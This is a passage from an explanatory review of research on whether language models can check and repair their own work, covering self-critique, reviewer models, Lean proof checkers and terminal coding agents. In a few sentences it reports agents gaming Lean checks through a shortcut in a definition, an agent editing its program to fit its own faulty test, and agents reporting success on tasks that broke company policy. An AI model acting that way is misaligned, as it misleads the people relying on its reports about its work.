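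These errors alone do not explain a fall from 16% to 2%. Given the error rates in the table, at least 13% of the graphs would have ended up correctly coloured if every later attempt had been as good as the first. The later attempts must have been much worse, probably because GPT-4 was responding to faults it had invented. In one published run, its second colouring had a single fault, between points 3 and 11. When GPT-4 checked that colouring, it missed the fault and reported faults between three other pairs of points, none of them connected. Its next colouring had two faults.

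Misses caused more of the harm in the Game of 24. GPT-4 judged 95.5% of random expressions correctly, but only 71% of its own. It solves about 5% of these problems in one attempt, so most of its misjudgements of its own expressions were probably misses, each of which ends the loop with a wrong answer. An error rate measured on constructed examples can therefore understate how often a model will misjudge its own output.

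Blocksworld is the exception because GPT-4 started with more correct plans and made fewer errors when checking them. At the measured rates, it would accept about 34 of its 40 correct first plans and 11 of its 60 wrong ones, then try again on the other 55 or so. Retrying produced more new correct plans than it lost, for a net gain of 15 points.

With better checking, a model can come close to matching the exact program. When GPT-4 was prompted to reason step by step before giving a verdict on the Game of 24, its false alarm rate fell to 4.3% and its miss rate to 0.2%. The loop then solved 32% of the problems, though each verdict took about 17 times as many output tokens. In graph colouring, the same change left the false alarm rate at 60.2%, and the loop solved no problems.

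### How much the feedback adds

The team then varied the feedback that the exact checker gave GPT-4. The checker could report only that the answer was wrong, name the first error, or list every error. In another condition, the checker gave no feedback, and the system repeated the original question until an answer passed or the attempts ran out.

| Domain | "Wrong" only | First error | All errors | 15 fresh attempts | 25 fresh attempts |
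|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 36 | 38 | – | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the detail of the feedback makes very little difference. This holds in three of the domains but not in Blocksworld, where naming the first error scored 27 points higher than a bare rejection and 15 points higher than 25 fresh attempts. VAL names the step that cannot run and the condition it violates, which may be easier to act on than a pair of clashing colours.

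Elsewhere, plain resampling did about as well as feedback or better, given enough attempts. Each attempt also uses fewer tokens, because the prompt never grows. With 150 attempts, GPT-4 solved 70% of the Game of 24 problems. But the gain depends on the checker. When the team took the most common of 15 answers without checking them, the scores were 6%, 14%, 42% and 4%, almost the same as for one attempt.

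### What has changed since GPT-4

Newer models lose less accuracy when they reconsider an answer, but they still gain little from it. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) showed models their own answers and asked whether to keep or revise them. On a four-choice test of mathematical reasoning, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2's from 84.2% to 83.1%. These losses are far smaller than GPT-3.5's on CommonSenseQA, although the tests differ and both GPT-5 models are now well behind the best.

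The team also compared revising an answer with answering the question from scratch, using five older models. On the mathematics test, revision made no reliable difference for four of them and lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 2 points. According to the paper, revision produced no significant gains anywhere, but its results include a significant gain of 1.8 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on questions about the order of events.

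The team then told the five models whether each answer was right, without giving the correct answer. Accuracy rose for all five, by 1.1 to 7.4 points compared with unaided revision. The models fixed 17% to 41% of their wrong answers, while guessing at random among the three remaining options would fix 33%. They kept at least 97% of their right answers, which accounted for most of the weaker models' gain.

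Models have become useful judges of mathematics written in ordinary language. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on olympiad proofs that other models had written and human experts had graded. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, ranged from 76.6% for the small open model Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

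A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step checking lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%, mainly because the model rejected more correct proofs. When the judge missed an error, it had often either repeated the proof's faulty reasoning or supplied a missing argument itself without noticing that the proof lacked one.

Naik and colleagues reduced both kinds of error by combining 12 verdicts from eight prompts and accepting a proof only if at least eight of the verdicts were favourable. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on one set of proofs from 75.5% to 85.2%. Merging the prompts into one long prompt did not have this effect.

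Even the improved judges accept many wrong proofs when most of the proofs they check are wrong. With the combined prompts, the open model GPT-OSS-120B had a false alarm rate and a miss rate of about 14% each. If half the submitted proofs are wrong, 14% of the proofs it accepts will be wrong. If nine in ten are wrong, as may well be the case on unsolved problems, that share rises to 59%.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent that writes, checks and revises proofs in natural language. DeepMind tested it on 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI system screened the conjectures before human experts evaluated them. The study counted 13 results, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that this figure combines solutions with answers found in the existing literature.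 According to *LeanMarathon* (2026), DeepMind reported solving four of the problems autonomously.

### A proof checker as supervisor

A proof assistant can do much of the experts' work. In the widely used proof assistant Lean, proofs are written as code, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which combines Lean with agents based on the company's Gemini models. An agent writes part of a proof, Lean reports any errors, and the agent revises it. Only a proof that Lean accepts counts as a solution.

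AlphaProof Nexus also lets the agent edit only the marked regions of each Lean file, according to *h1* (2026). Some regions hold the proof, and others hold values that the problem leaves open, such as whether the conjecture is true or false. The agent can therefore prove or refute a conjecture but cannot replace it with an easier one.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the developers ran the agent on all 353 Erdős problems that an open repository then held in Lean form, and that it resolved nine. A failure rate of about 97% would make a fallible judge's approvals hard to trust. Here the failures used computing time but left no wrong proofs for mathematicians to sort through.

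*Eureka* (2026) reports that a much simpler loop, which alternated between a model's attempts and Lean's checks, solved the same nine problems, though it cost more on the hardest. As in the resampling result with GPT-4, most of the benefit came from repeated attempts and an exact check. In Eureka's own Lean service, checking proofs took only 9% of the running time, while generating them took 86%. OpenAI also released results on ten open problems in August 2026, each with a Lean certificate.

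Lean guarantees that a proof it accepts establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what the mathematician intended. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a project in which agents got 34 of 71 Lean tasks accepted through a shortcut in a definition instead of a real proof. *Turing Agent* (2026) uses one agent to translate statements and another to write proofs, but the translation still depends on judgement.

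Translation can also introduce false alarms, so a supervisor built around an exact checker may not be exact itself. *LeanSide* (2026) converts students' written proofs into Lean and checks them there. Of 56 proofs that experts considered fully correct, the system marked 11 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete, a combined false alarm rate of 27%.

### Is checking easier than solving?

For many problems, including graph colouring, a program can check a proposed solution quickly even if finding one could take extremely long. The belief that a model should be able to check what it cannot solve borrows from this idea in complexity theory. Stechly and colleagues object that the idea applies to algorithms, and that a language model asked for a verdict may not be running the checking algorithm. Their colouring results support this objection. GPT-4 judged 72.4% of the 500 colourings correctly,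 but always answering "incorrect" would have scored 76.4%.

Results from newer models give more support to the claim that checking is easier than solving. Naik and colleagues found that small models came within about ten points of frontier models at judging olympiad proofs, although frontier models are much stronger at solving such problems. But all the models they tested still accepted some incorrect proofs and rejected some correct ones, so the fact that checking is easier does not make a model reliable enough to supervise.

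Checking is reliably easier than solving when a program applies a formal criterion. This checker can be simple even if the solver is complex. It guarantees only what the criterion covers, so code that passes its tests may still fail on a case the tests omit. In the *Reflexion* experiments, 16% of the solutions that passed the agent's own tests on one Python benchmark were wrong, and the agent did slightly worse there than GPT-4 did in a single attempt.

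When deciding whether an answer is correct requires judgment, the checker faces much the same difficulty as the solver. An olympiad grader must decide which gaps in a proof are acceptable, and Naik and colleagues' results shifted when they counted proofs with six points out of seven as correct. Tao and colleagues also asked models to infer a film reviewer's score from the text of the review. For all five older models, squared error was 8% to 29% higher when they revised their answers than when they answered afresh. A checker from a different model family might make different mistakes, but it would still have no exact rule to apply.

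Many agent tasks include some questions that a program can check exactly and others that it cannot. For the cracked kettle, a program can check that the payment system has recorded a $40 refund to the right card, but it cannot tell from the customer's description whether the kettle broke in the post or the customer dropped it.

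## What happens when only the reviewer is changed

When GPT-4 coloured graphs and checked its own colourings, it produced the answers, the verdicts and the revisions, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the poor result. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, ran a cleaner experiment on 100 olympiad mathematics problems, keeping the solver and its first answers fixed and changing only the reviewer. Here, a reviewer is a verifier that explains its objections.

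### Three reviewers for the same answers

The solver was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, and it answered 52 of the 100 problems correctly. Every problem had a numerical answer, so a program could grade the answers. Each reviewer saw the problem and the last part of the solution, but not the correct answer, and either accepted the solution or rejected it with a written critique. After a rejection, the solver received its solution and the critique and wrote one revision, which became the final answer.

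The first reviewer was the same model as the solver. The second was gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The third was Llama-3.1-8B, an older Meta model that can solve almost none of these problems.

| Reviewer | Final accuracy | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected (false alarms) | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | – | – | 668 |
| Same model | 58% | 41 of 48 (85%) | 18 of 52 (35%) | 2,207 |
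| gpt-oss-20b | 64% | 27 of 48 (56%) | 1 of 52 (2%) | 3,511 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 2 of 48 (4%) | 0 of 52 (0%) | 1,353 |

In a test that compares results problem by problem, the gain with gpt-oss-20b is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0005). The six points from self-review could be due to chance (p = 0.146), and so could the difference between the two reviewers (p = 0.238).

As the reviewer, Llama-3.1-8B changed no final answers and doubled token use. Its reviews were fluent, but one described a calculation as correct when it gave 6 instead of 133. With a longer prompt, the same model had returned mostly empty text, so Tanveer doesn't treat its uselessness as a fixed property of the model.

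### The four outcomes of a rejection

When the reviewer rejects an answer, the solver can replace a wrong answer with a correct one (repair), a correct answer with a wrong one (damage), or one wrong answer with another. It can also ignore the objection and return the same answer.

| Outcome | Same model | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Damage | 3 | 0 | 0 |
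| Ignored, answer was wrong | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Ignored, answer was correct | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer to another wrong answer | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| All rejections | 59 | 28 | 2 |

"Ignored" means only that the answer stayed the same. The solver may have considered the objection and disagreed with it.

Only the first two rows affect accuracy. Self-review repaired 9 of the 48 wrong answers and damaged 3 of the 52 correct ones, so its recovery rate was 19%, its disruption rate 6% and its break-even failure rate about 24%. With gpt-oss-20b, the recovery rate was 25% and the disruption rate zero, but that zero is based on only 52 correct answers. If the true disruption rate were 5%, an experiment of this size would still show no damage about 7% of the time. The break-even failure rate would then be 17%, higher than the failure rate of many working agents.

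### Why catching more errors helped less

Self-review rejected more wrong answers than gpt-oss-20b did, 41 against 27. After self-review, the solver changed 32 of the 41 answers, and 9 of the new answers were correct. After review by gpt-oss-20b, it changed 24 of the 27, and 12 were correct. The objections from gpt-oss-20b may have been more useful, or the additional errors that self-review caught may have been harder to fix. With so few cases, the difference could also be due to chance.

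Self-review also raised 18 false alarms, while gpt-oss-20b raised one. This is the best-supported difference between the two reviewers. There were 17 problems where only self-review raised a false alarm and none where only gpt-oss-20b did. In one case, self-review rejected the correct answer, 17, with an irrelevant argument about circles through the points of a triangle, and the solver changed its answer to 7.

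Tanveer's title attributes the difference in results to which answers the reviewers reject rather than to how well the solver repairs them. The counts only half support this, since three of the six points separating the reviewers come from damaged answers and the other three from fewer repairs. False alarms did little harm because the solver kept its correct answer in 15 of the 18 cases.

In the three cases where the solver did change a correct answer, the new answer was wrong each time. Tanveer therefore works out what would have happened if the solver had obeyed every false alarm and made the same nine repairs:

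52 − 18 + 9 = 43

Accuracy would have fallen nine points below the result with no reviewer, and the break-even failure rate would have risen from 24% to 65%. The calculation assumes that the solver always ends with a wrong answer when it obeys a false alarm, but only three cases support this. It also assumes that the nine wrong answers the solver refused to change would have stayed wrong. Even if the solver had corrected all nine, the total would only have returned to 52.

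Tanveer calls the solver's resistance "revision inertia". It was selective, as the solver changed its answer after 78% of the valid objections but only 17% of the false alarms. The solver may have been able to recognise bad critiques. Or wrong answers may be less stable, so that a solver reworking a problem it can't solve tends to reach a different answer regardless of the critique.

Separating these explanations requires a condition in which the solver reconsiders without any critique, and Tanveer did not run one. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) included this control in *Beyond Final Accuracy*, a study of messages between models. They selected cases in which one run had the right answer and another the wrong one. When Qwen3-4B reconsidered with no message, it fixed 7% to 14% of its wrong answers, depending on the benchmark, and kept 92% to 98% of its correct ones. At those rates, reconsidering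 all of Tanveer's answers without a critique would fix three to seven wrong answers and spoil one to four correct ones. The models and questions differ, but some of the six points from self-review may have come from the second attempt rather than the review.

Which reviewer is better also depends on what happens to rejected answers. Suppose the system withholds them and never asks for a revision. Self-review accepted 41 answers, of which 34 were correct (83%), while gpt-oss-20b accepted 72, of which 51 were correct (71%). An operator who mainly wants the released answers to be correct would choose self-review, but would release far fewer answers.

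*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compares verifiers on this basis. It defines "verifier gain" as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the solver's own accuracy. The gain is 31 points for self-review and 19 for gpt-oss-20b. This estimates the most a system could gain by discarding rejected answers and drawing new ones until the verifier accepts. In such a system, when the verifier rejects a correct answer, the solver has to make another attempt, but it never has to respond to a bad argument against the correct answer.

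In these comparisons, a limit on the provider's service cut off 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews, and Tanveer counted them as acceptances. This flaw probably understates how many errors the model would have caught. It could also hide some false alarms, but even if all 16 unfinished reviews had concerned correct answers, the false alarm rate would be only 1 in 36.

### When most revisions are wrong

Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, measured how often models that change an answer end up with a wrong one. They tested a single round of self-correction and several rounds of debate, in which three copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own. In each of the 14 combinations of model, benchmark and method, between 53% and 94% of the new answers were wrong.

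These figures show little about whether review harms accuracy, because replacing one wrong answer with another wastes tokens but doesn't change the score.

In Tanveer's experiment, half of the answers changed after gpt-oss-20b's objections were still wrong, but accuracy rose by 12 points. In the debates, GPT-4.1 also improved even though 84% of its changes produced wrong answers. Its accuracy on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 36.7% to 45.2%, the largest gain of any model. Much of that gain came in the first exchange, and the team thinks voting among the three copies may explain it. The very small Llama-3.2-1B had the largest loss, 9.0 points on grade-school mathematics. Accuracy in the other six groups of debates changed by between −1.2 and +5.4 points.

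Nilayam and colleagues also predict that extra agents or rounds cannot raise expected accuracy as long as most changes produce wrong answers. This does not follow, because a system in which nine out of ten changes produce a wrong answer will still improve if it rarely changes a correct answer.

The paper reports that the models rarely damaged correct answers, which made up less than 2% of the answers they changed. That figure can't be right for Llama-3.2-1B. In self-correction, the model changed 159 answers, and about 18 of the new ones were correct. If 2% of the original answers had been correct, the model would have lost about three correct answers and gained about 18, so accuracy would have risen, but it fell by 10 points. The debate results have the same problem. About 27 of the 426 changes ended in a correct answer, and at a rate of 2%, fewer than nine would have replaced one, yet accuracy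 fell by 9 points.

Answers that the grading program couldn't read might explain part of these falls, since the team left them out of its count of changes. But the team kept such answers below 6%, too few to explain the falls fully. Llama-3.2-1B must therefore have damaged many more correct answers than the paper reports. Its share of wrong revisions, the highest of any model, includes a good deal of harm as well as wasted effort.

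The debates also show how much solvers differ in how often they change their answers. On the same hard mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 changed its answer at 9.2% of opportunities and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 1.3%, although they started with similar accuracy. Tanveer's solver was also a Gemini model. With the same reviewer, a solver that changes its answers more readily might have lost many of the 15 correct answers that Tanveer's solver kept.

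### A precise reviewer that changed little

In Tanveer's experiment, the reviewer with fewer false alarms also had more influence. The solver changed its answer after 86% of rejections from gpt-oss-20b and 59% of those from a reviewer running the solver's own model. Higher precision can also come with less influence, as in an earlier study that Tanveer cites. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of organising copies of gpt-oss-120b on 4,181 olympiad problems. In the pipeline, a planner divides up the problem, a solver answers it, and a reviewer sends objections to the solver as advice. In the discussion, three copies work on one shared answer and submit it only when all of them approve.

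| | Pipeline | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Objections that pointed to a real error (precision) | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful objections after which the answer changed (uptake) | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Reviewer-guided repair rate | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| False alarms that left a correct answer unchanged | 92% | 71% |
| Correct at first submission | 72.8% | 78.6% |
| Correct after retries | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The system with the more precise reviewer solved fewer problems. In one run, the reviewer supplied a corrected answer, but the pipeline still submitted the old one. First submissions are the fairer comparison for most agents, because a retry began only after an outside evaluator had marked the answer wrong.

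Low uptake is an obvious possible explanation, but the two systems also differ in other ways. The discussion used about 54% more tokens, and any of its three members could improve the answer directly. The team therefore varied how objections reached the solver within the pipeline. Requiring the solver to acknowledge each objection lowered uptake to 17.5% and final accuracy to 82.5%. The solver could acknowledge an objection without changing its answer. Putting the objection directly into the solver's working context worked better, with 86.3% accuracy.

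Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that more direct delivery helps a solver follow good advice. It did help compared with the version that required an acknowledgement. But compared with the original pipeline, accuracy rose by about a point while uptake fell from 33.6% to 22.7%, so higher uptake can't explain that gain. In a smaller test with Google's Gemma 3 27B, the reviewer was again more precise and uptake was again much lower in the pipeline (9.2% against 74.2%), but the systems ranked differently by accuracy.

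Raising uptake is also risky, because the solver may accept more bad objections as well. Li and colleagues measured both effects by giving Qwen3-4B either another run's answer or that run's full reasoning. On medical exam questions, the model given only the answer fixed 39% of its wrong answers and kept 80% of its correct ones when the other run was wrong. Given the full reasoning, it fixed 80% of its wrong answers but kept only 42% of its correct ones when the other run was wrong. The same trade-off appeared on all four benchmarks.

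### How much better than the solver must the reviewer be?

A natural remedy is to use a reviewer that is better at the task than the solver. Chen (2026), in *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this with supervisors that assess each step of a solution in words. The solver then rewrites its solution, for up to four rounds. Chen defines the supervisor's lead as its accuracy when working alone minus the solver's. These are seven of the eleven pairs for which the paper gives both scores:

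| Benchmark | Supervisor | Solver | Lead, points | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | Gemma 4 31B | gpt-oss-20b | +77.5 | +58.3 |
| AIME | GPT-5.4 Nano, high effort | GPT-5.4 Nano, low effort | 0.0 | +63.3 |
| AIME | GLM-5.1 | Nemotron-3-Super | +2.5 | −10.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | Gemma 4 31B | gpt-oss-20b | +12.8 | +1.7 |
| GPQA | GLM-5.1 | Nemotron-3-Super | +7.0 | −18.1 |
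| LiveCodeBench (programming) | Gemma 4 31B | gpt-oss-20b | +10.0 | −33.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | GLM-5.1 | Nemotron-3-Super | −1.1 | −63.5 |

Chen reports a correlation of 0.90 between lead and gain, but the correlation across all eleven pairs is 0.64. The published figure can be reproduced only by omitting the two pairs in which a model supervised itself at a different effort setting. Omitting two more pairs, both with gpt-oss-20b as the solver on AIME, lowers the correlation from 0.90 to 0.51, which is weak evidence from only seven pairs. The gains are also somewhat inflated, because Chen reports the best result among four round limits for each pair, from a single run.

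Some of the solo scores look unreliable too. GPT-5.4 Nano reportedly solves 26.7% of the AIME problems alone, but 88.9% when a vote over five of its answers is used without a supervisor. Voting rarely produces such a large gain for a model that is usually wrong. The solo score probably comes from different settings, in which case much of the 63.3-point gain is not due to supervision.

The programming results show most clearly that a supervisor can be better at a task than the model it supervises and still not help. Gemma 4 31B solves 80% of the problems alone and gpt-oss-20b solves 70%, but gpt-oss-20b solved at most 36.3% under Gemma's supervision. Chen's explanation is that programming errors often appear only when the program runs, so a supervisor that works in words can't find them.

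*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this explanation. The study used 116 medium and hard problems from the same benchmark, and its reviewers could not run the code either. Each reviewer received the same drafts and wrote the final program itself.

| Draft by | Reviewer | Passed before review | Passed after review | Failed drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
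|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |

A reviewer that only read the code produced a gain of 18 points, so the lack of execution cannot by itself explain a loss of 34. A mismatch between Chen's solo and supervised runs, as on AIME, is at least as plausible an explanation. Xiang and colleagues' results support the broader idea that relative ability matters. The weaker model lowered the stronger one's pass rate by 8.6 points. Its recovery rate of 30% and disruption rate of 12% put the break-even failure rate at 29%, but only 8.6% of Claude's drafts failed.

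The best pairing in the table, GPT-5.5 followed by a review from Claude Opus 4.7, passed 89.7% of the problems at $0.44 each. Claude Opus 4.7 alone passed 91.4% at $0.23 each, so a developer with access to it would have done better to use it without GPT-5.5's first draft.

This is common. In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, Zhang and Shrestha (2026) had each model review the other in 48 pairs of open models, again with the reviewer writing the final answer. When the stronger model reviewed, the result beat the weaker model in 42 pairs but beat the stronger model in only one. On average, it scored 3.1 points below the stronger model alone. When the weaker model reviewed, it lowered accuracy in 22 pairs.

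The stronger reviewers did worse because they followed the answers they were reading. When the first model got a question wrong that the stronger reviewer could answer correctly alone, the final answer was correct only 40% of the time. For example, Qwen3-8B correctly counted 11 primes up to 31 when working alone. As a reviewer, it wrote down the correct limit but then copied the other model's list, which stopped at 29, and answered 10. Tanveer's arrangement avoids this failure because the reviewer only objects and the solver rewrites the answer.

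A reviewer from another model family might help for reasons other than greater ability if it makes different mistakes. Lu and colleagues found support for this across 37 models and nine benchmarks. Verifiers from other families had larger verifier gains than models checking themselves, and the more a verifier's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Models checking themselves in these experiments accepted too many wrong answers, whereas Tanveer's self-reviewer flagged too many correct ones. The typical error of self-review evidently depends on the model and the prompt.

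Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found less advantage in using a different model as the reviewer. The test used 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. GPT-5.4 did not detect them significantly better than Claude did in a fresh session. Combining one review from each model found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement might come more from GPT-5.4's ability than from using two different models. Song measured only detection, and nobody revised the work afterwards.

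Tanveer's result has the same ambiguity. The reviewer, gpt-oss-20b, differs from the solver in both family and ability, and the paper doesn't report how many of the 100 problems it solves alone, which would have taken another 100 calls to measure. If it solves more than 64, a developer should use it as the solver and drop the review. If it solves fewer, the two models together solved more problems than either does alone.

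## Terminal agents that test their own work

The reviewers in Tanveer's experiment could only read a solution and comment on it. An agent that writes software can also run it. Luo and colleagues followed ten agents that check their work this way, known as terminal agents because they work by typing commands. Each agent verifies its own work, but its evidence comes from compilers, tests and the finished program.

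The agents attempted each of the 89 tasks in TerminalBench 2.1 three times. They all ran in Terminus-2, a simple framework whose basic instructions to the model do not include testing its finished work.

### Grading a solution the agent later changed

Judging whether a check was right requires knowing whether the solution was correct when the agent ran the check. A benchmark normally grades only the end of a run, and by then the agent may have revised its solution several times.

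Luo and colleagues had three language models read each trajectory and mark the earliest point at which the agent had a complete solution it could have submitted, right or wrong. The models marked the exact tool call, because agents often write a program and test it in the same turn. They also recorded what the agent's first round of checks showed, without seeing the official grade. A majority vote settled most disagreements. The team then started a fresh copy of the environment, replayed the recorded commands up to the marked point, and ran the official grader. This candidate-state replay produced a valid grade in 98% of the runs they tried it on.

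In one run, GLM-5.2 had to complete a proof that n + m = m + n in Coq, a proof assistant. The agent filled both gaps in the proof, but this version failed the official grader when replayed. The agent's next command ran the Coq compiler, which rejected line 13 and printed the two expressions it could not match. The agent replaced the faulty step and compiled the proof again, and this version passed. The team counts this as a wrong first solution whose error the agent detected and repaired.

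An error counts as detected here if the output of the first checks visibly contradicts the task, even if the agent doesn't notice. The agent may therefore have left some detected errors unrepaired because it didn't notice them in the output.

The labels and grades also contain errors. On 20 trajectories whose labels people had corrected, the three annotating models each scored between 77% and 87%. A faulty official grader can make a correct pass look like a miss. Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of the 89 tasks for version 2.1, including one whose instructions specified PostgreSQL while its tests checked for Spark SQL output.

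### What the checks found

The agents checked their first complete solution in 99.5% of cases. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time. But the checks flagged only 61% of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired only 49% of those. Of the solutions that passed, 52% were correct, not much better than the 32% for all first solutions.

For 100 first solutions by an average agent, these rates give the following counts. The counts are approximate because they come from multiplying averages over ten quite different models.

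| First solution | Check exposed an error | Check did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 42, of which 21 later repaired | 26 (misses) | 68 |
| Correct | 3 (false alarms) | 29 (correct passes) | 32 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

A pass means little because the misses are almost as numerous as the correct passes. The averages also hide large differences between models, as these six show (all figures in percent):

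| Model | First solution correct | Final solution correct | Wrong solutions detected | Detected errors repaired | Passes that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12 | 27 | 70 | 24 | 30 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21 | 46 | 66 | 33 | 42 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32 | 57 | 63 | 55 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41 | 77 | 49 | 68 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49 | 78 | 58 | 71 | 67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49 | 79 | 50 | 75 | 64 |

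Across all ten models, agents with higher final accuracy tended to detect a smaller share of their errors (correlation −0.92). A strong model probably makes fewer of the mistakes that show up as soon as the program runs, so its remaining mistakes are harder to find.

As a result, weak and strong agents fail for different reasons. In 100 runs, Qwen3.5-9B fails about 73 times, and in about 47 of those its first check exposed an error that the agent never repaired. GPT-5.5 fails about 21 times, and only about 6 of those failures follow an exposed error. In most of the others, the first check missed an error. Developers should therefore work first on repair for weak agents and on better checks for strong ones.

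Luo and colleagues emphasise a correlation of 0.98 between an agent's repair rate and its final accuracy. Part of this correlation arises because every repaired solution also counts as a final success. A model that is good at the tasks will also tend to be good at repairs.

Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists a stronger agent, GPT-6 Astra, at 87.4% in September 2026, and the Terminal-Bench team has since reached version 4.0. If the pattern in the table continues, most of the errors newer agents make will go undetected.

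### Why accuracy still rises

Accuracy rose by 25 points on average between the first complete solution and the final one. Accuracy can rise this much even when checks miss 39% of errors, because the checks rarely raise false alarms. In the example of 100 solutions, the agent repairs 21 and receives 3 false alarms. Even if every false alarm led the agent to spoil a correct solution, the recovery rate would be 31%, the disruption rate 9% and the break-even failure rate about 23%. The agents' first solutions failed 68% of the time, well above that break-even rate.

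A model that rereads its answer relies on the same knowledge that produced it, but the Coq compiler gave GLM-5.2 information it didn't have when it wrote the proof. The compiler's result didn't depend on how convincing the proof looked, and its message showed where the error was, much as the plan validator did in Blocksworld. These agents' checks also raised fewer false alarms, although the models and tasks differ. They flagged fewer than 10% of correct solutions, while Tanveer's solver flagged 35% of its own correct answers when it reviewed them without tools.

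The 25 points include the effect of everything the agent did after its first solution, so they don't measure the effect of checking alone. In a model-by-model calculation, about 19 of the points come from repairing errors that the first check exposed. The other six must come mainly from errors that the first check missed and the agent fixed later.

The first solution is also an unfairly low baseline. An agent that plans to compile a proof has little reason to check every line beforehand, and the annotation rules count its draft as a complete solution even if the agent later calls it preliminary. If the agent had to submit without running anything, it might take more care and write a more accurate first solution. Luo and colleagues did not test this.

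Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, came closer to a controlled comparison. They ran agents on 500 real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects, varying the instructions about writing new test files. GPT-5.2 rarely wrote test files by default. When asked to, it wrote them for about 95% of the tasks, but it solved 359 tasks either way. With the request, it solved 27 tasks it had failed without it and failed 27 it had solved, which could easily be ordinary variation between two runs.

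When told not to write test files, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 13 fewer tasks and used 49% fewer input tokens. DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner solved 9 fewer tasks and used 33% fewer input tokens. Neither drop in tasks solved was statistically significant, but the result for Kimi is compatible with a loss of up to 6.4 points. The agents could still run the project's existing tests and short commands, so the experiment provides little evidence about the value of running code in general.

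The content of the test files may help to explain the weak effect. All five models that wrote enough test files to analyse wrote more lines that print a value than lines that compare a value with an expected one. When a line only prints a value, the model still has to rely on its own judgement to decide whether the value is right.

### Tests that repeat the agent's mistake

An agent that misreads a specification can write a program and a test that agree with each other and are both wrong. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) reports this problem in much newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each of its 69 tasks has 5 to 15 steps that build on the agent's earlier code, with a time limit of two to four hours per step. In one run, Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the order of a command's arguments while building a mail server. A specification in its workspace gave the correct order,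 but the agent changed the program to match a test it had written.

Passing the tests that a developer supplies may not be enough either. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a web page layout program that passed every public test but sized one type of element incorrectly. Only 2 public tests covered that type, compared with 22 hidden tests.

According to Zeng and colleagues, the runs that passed the same steps differed mainly in what the agent compared its work with. In a successful run on a task about encrypted connections, Claude Opus 5.5 found and built an established conformance suite, then fixed the bugs it exposed. In a failing run, Gemini 4 Argon tested only against one existing program. In another successful run, the agent compared an upgraded application with the original and noticed that two requests now behaved differently. In both successful runs, the expected result came from a source unaffected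 by the agent's misreading.

An agent can fail at some goals without getting an error message. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) tested agents on business tasks, which they carried out by writing code for a company's management software. A wrong field name stops the program, but a breach of company policy usually does not. The agent almost always reported success.

A verifier that starts in a new session can run a wider range of tests than the builder, even when both use the same model. In a small study of planted faults, *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026), such a verifier caught 95% of the faults, while the builder's own tests caught 85%.

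### Learning to check from a stronger model

Luo and colleagues also tried to train small models to check their work better. The usual method, distillation, trains a small "student" model on runs by a stronger "teacher". But these runs show only how to check and repair the teacher's solutions, whose mistakes may differ from the student's.

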